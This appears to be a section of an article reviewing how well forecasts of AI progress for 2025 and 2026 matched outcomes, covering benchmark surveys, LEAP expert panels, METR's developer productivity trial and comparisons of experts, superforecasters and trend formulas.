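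### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

By early 2025, 421 people had completed a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, about what would happen by the end of that year. The deadlines for all the questions have passed, so the results can show whether forecasts were too high or too low. The table gives Epoch AI's comparison of the median forecasts with the results.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
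|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
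| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good, with two nearly exact, two too low and one too high. But the forecasters were unlike AI researchers in general. Most had heard of the survey through the AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X, and half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. The survey had attracted people who already expected rapid progress, which is what happened. The same people might have forecast badly in a year of slow progress.

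Some forecasters also benefited from new information. OpenAI announced its o3 model around the time the survey opened, and the organisers later raised the starting values to include its results. On FrontierMath, the value rose from 2% to 24%, which made it much easier to forecast 40%.

People who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as accurately as those who expected it later. Someone can predict these scores well and still doubt that high scores mean human-level AI is close, so comparing the accuracy of such predictions cannot settle when human-level AI will arrive.

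LEAP's experts made less accurate forecasts about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a survey held between 20 November and 20 December 2025, in which the median expert expected the best score to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 33% on one set of problems, matching the forecast for 2030. The institute concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress.

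The result is less dramatic when counted in problems. According to a reader's comment below the institute's post, the set contained only 15, so GPT-5.2 had solved five and the median forecast of 14% corresponded to about two. When the panel answered, four leading models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems. GPT-5.2 added two to that total. The forecast was still too low, but on such a short test a few lucky successes can raise a model's score by many percentage points. Todd gives a best score of 53% by the end of 2025, which would be eight problems out of 15. The institute's figure may differ because it covers a different model or set of problems.

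Other LEAP forecasts for 2026 were also too low, or soon will be. By May, AI could complete software tasks at 80% success that were nearly as long as experts had forecast for the end of the year. Todd reports that superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and that the companies passed $100 billion in July. His own FrontierMath forecast for the end of 2026 was 32%, which was higher than most, but the best score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026.

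Some forecasts of faster progress were too early. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored the rapid scenario they had helped write. They found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, developments it placed a year away would take about 18 months. In July they raised the estimate to about 75%. Revenue, however, grew faster than the scenario predicted. Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year in September 2026, compared with the $38 billion the scenario had forecast for the largest AI company.

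Todd finds that AI company leaders were generally too optimistic, but "only a little", since what they expected in six months took six to 18 months. The upper end is three times as long as they forecast. A threefold error matters little over six months, but it would turn a five-year forecast into 15 years.

### Benchmark scores and useful work

Forecasters can correctly predict an AI system's test score and still misjudge how much it helps its users. In 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned whether developers could use AI on each task. Economists had predicted that AI would reduce completion time by 39%, machine-learning researchers had predicted 38%, and the developers had predicted 24%. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI.

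All three groups were wrong about the direction of the effect. Even after using the tools themselves, the developers still wrongly estimated that AI had saved them 20% of their time. The trial covered only 16 people working on software they already knew, so it provides little evidence about beginners or unfamiliar code.

The result also became outdated quickly. METR tried to repeat the measurement with newer tools, but many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and some withheld the tasks they most wanted to use it for. According to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, METR concluded that the new study was too distorted to measure the speed-up cleanly, but that developers' behaviour and interviews suggested AI was helping them more in early 2026 than a year earlier. The speed-up that experts predicted may have arrived by 2026, but with newer tools than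 the ones they were asked about.

The same comment reports a METR finding that software maintainers would reject about half of the solutions that pass SWE-bench Verified's automatic tests. When maintainers judged the work, the length of task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete fell from about 50 minutes to about eight minutes. An expert who predicted low benchmark scores because AI's code was not good enough to use might therefore have been wrong about the scores but at least partly right about the code.

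Forecasts of AI's wider effects have sometimes been more accurate. Todd notes that most forecasters, including him, expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and none has appeared. Most of LEAP's forecasters expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the measured figure was 5.7%.

### Experts, superforecasters and trend lines

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, began running forecasting contests on AI benchmarks in 2021. Two reviews agree that progress exceeded most predictions but disagree about who underestimated it most. Sarma and colleagues report that superforecasters from the forecasting company Hypermind did, while Steinhardt's own predictions and those of the public forecasting site Metaculus were the best calibrated. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) states that experts underestimated progress even more than the forecasters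 did. The reviews may refer to different experts or different years.

Superforecasters have sometimes expected faster progress than experts. In spring 2026, LEAP asked when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks at 80% success. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median dates of 2028 for superforecasters and 2030 for experts. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the two groups also gave 2028 and 2030, respectively, for when AI would outperform superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasting skill. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several models statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The question remains open because parity falls short of outperforming them, but 2028 now looks more plausible.

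The Forecasting Research Institute compared individual forecasts from the 2022 tournament with two simple formulas, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. In both groups, the typical forecaster failed to beat either formula. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change formula, but it did not beat the trend formula.

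This comparison provides less evidence about AI than it appears to, because many of the 38 questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. A formula that predicts no change does well on both, but it would have failed badly on the AI benchmarks, where scores rose far more than either group expected.

AI progress sped up in 2024, and Todd explains that many of his early forecasts were about halfway between the older, slower trend and the new one. The new trend continued, so he would have done better to rely on it. He also treated gains in percentage points as equal steps. When a score is low, a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, so someone who expects two more points each time will soon make forecasts that are far too low.

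Many of the 2025 survey's forecasters expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew even faster. Tripling from the corrected figure of $6.4 billion for the end of 2024 would have given $19.2 billion, but the companies reached $30.4 billion.

The benchmark evidence rests on few independent tests. The 2022 tournament, the 2025 survey and LEAP's early results together cover 11 measures of AI capability, but correlation between the measures makes them less informative, as it does for experts who make the same mistakes. With an average correlation of 0.2, the 11 measures provide about as much evidence as four independent tests, and with 0.5, about as much as two. Nobody has measured the correlation, but it is probably high, since all 11 concern what language models could do between 2022 and 2026, and the same few companies built the best systems. None of the 11 involves physical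 work, where ESPAI's laundry forecast was too early.
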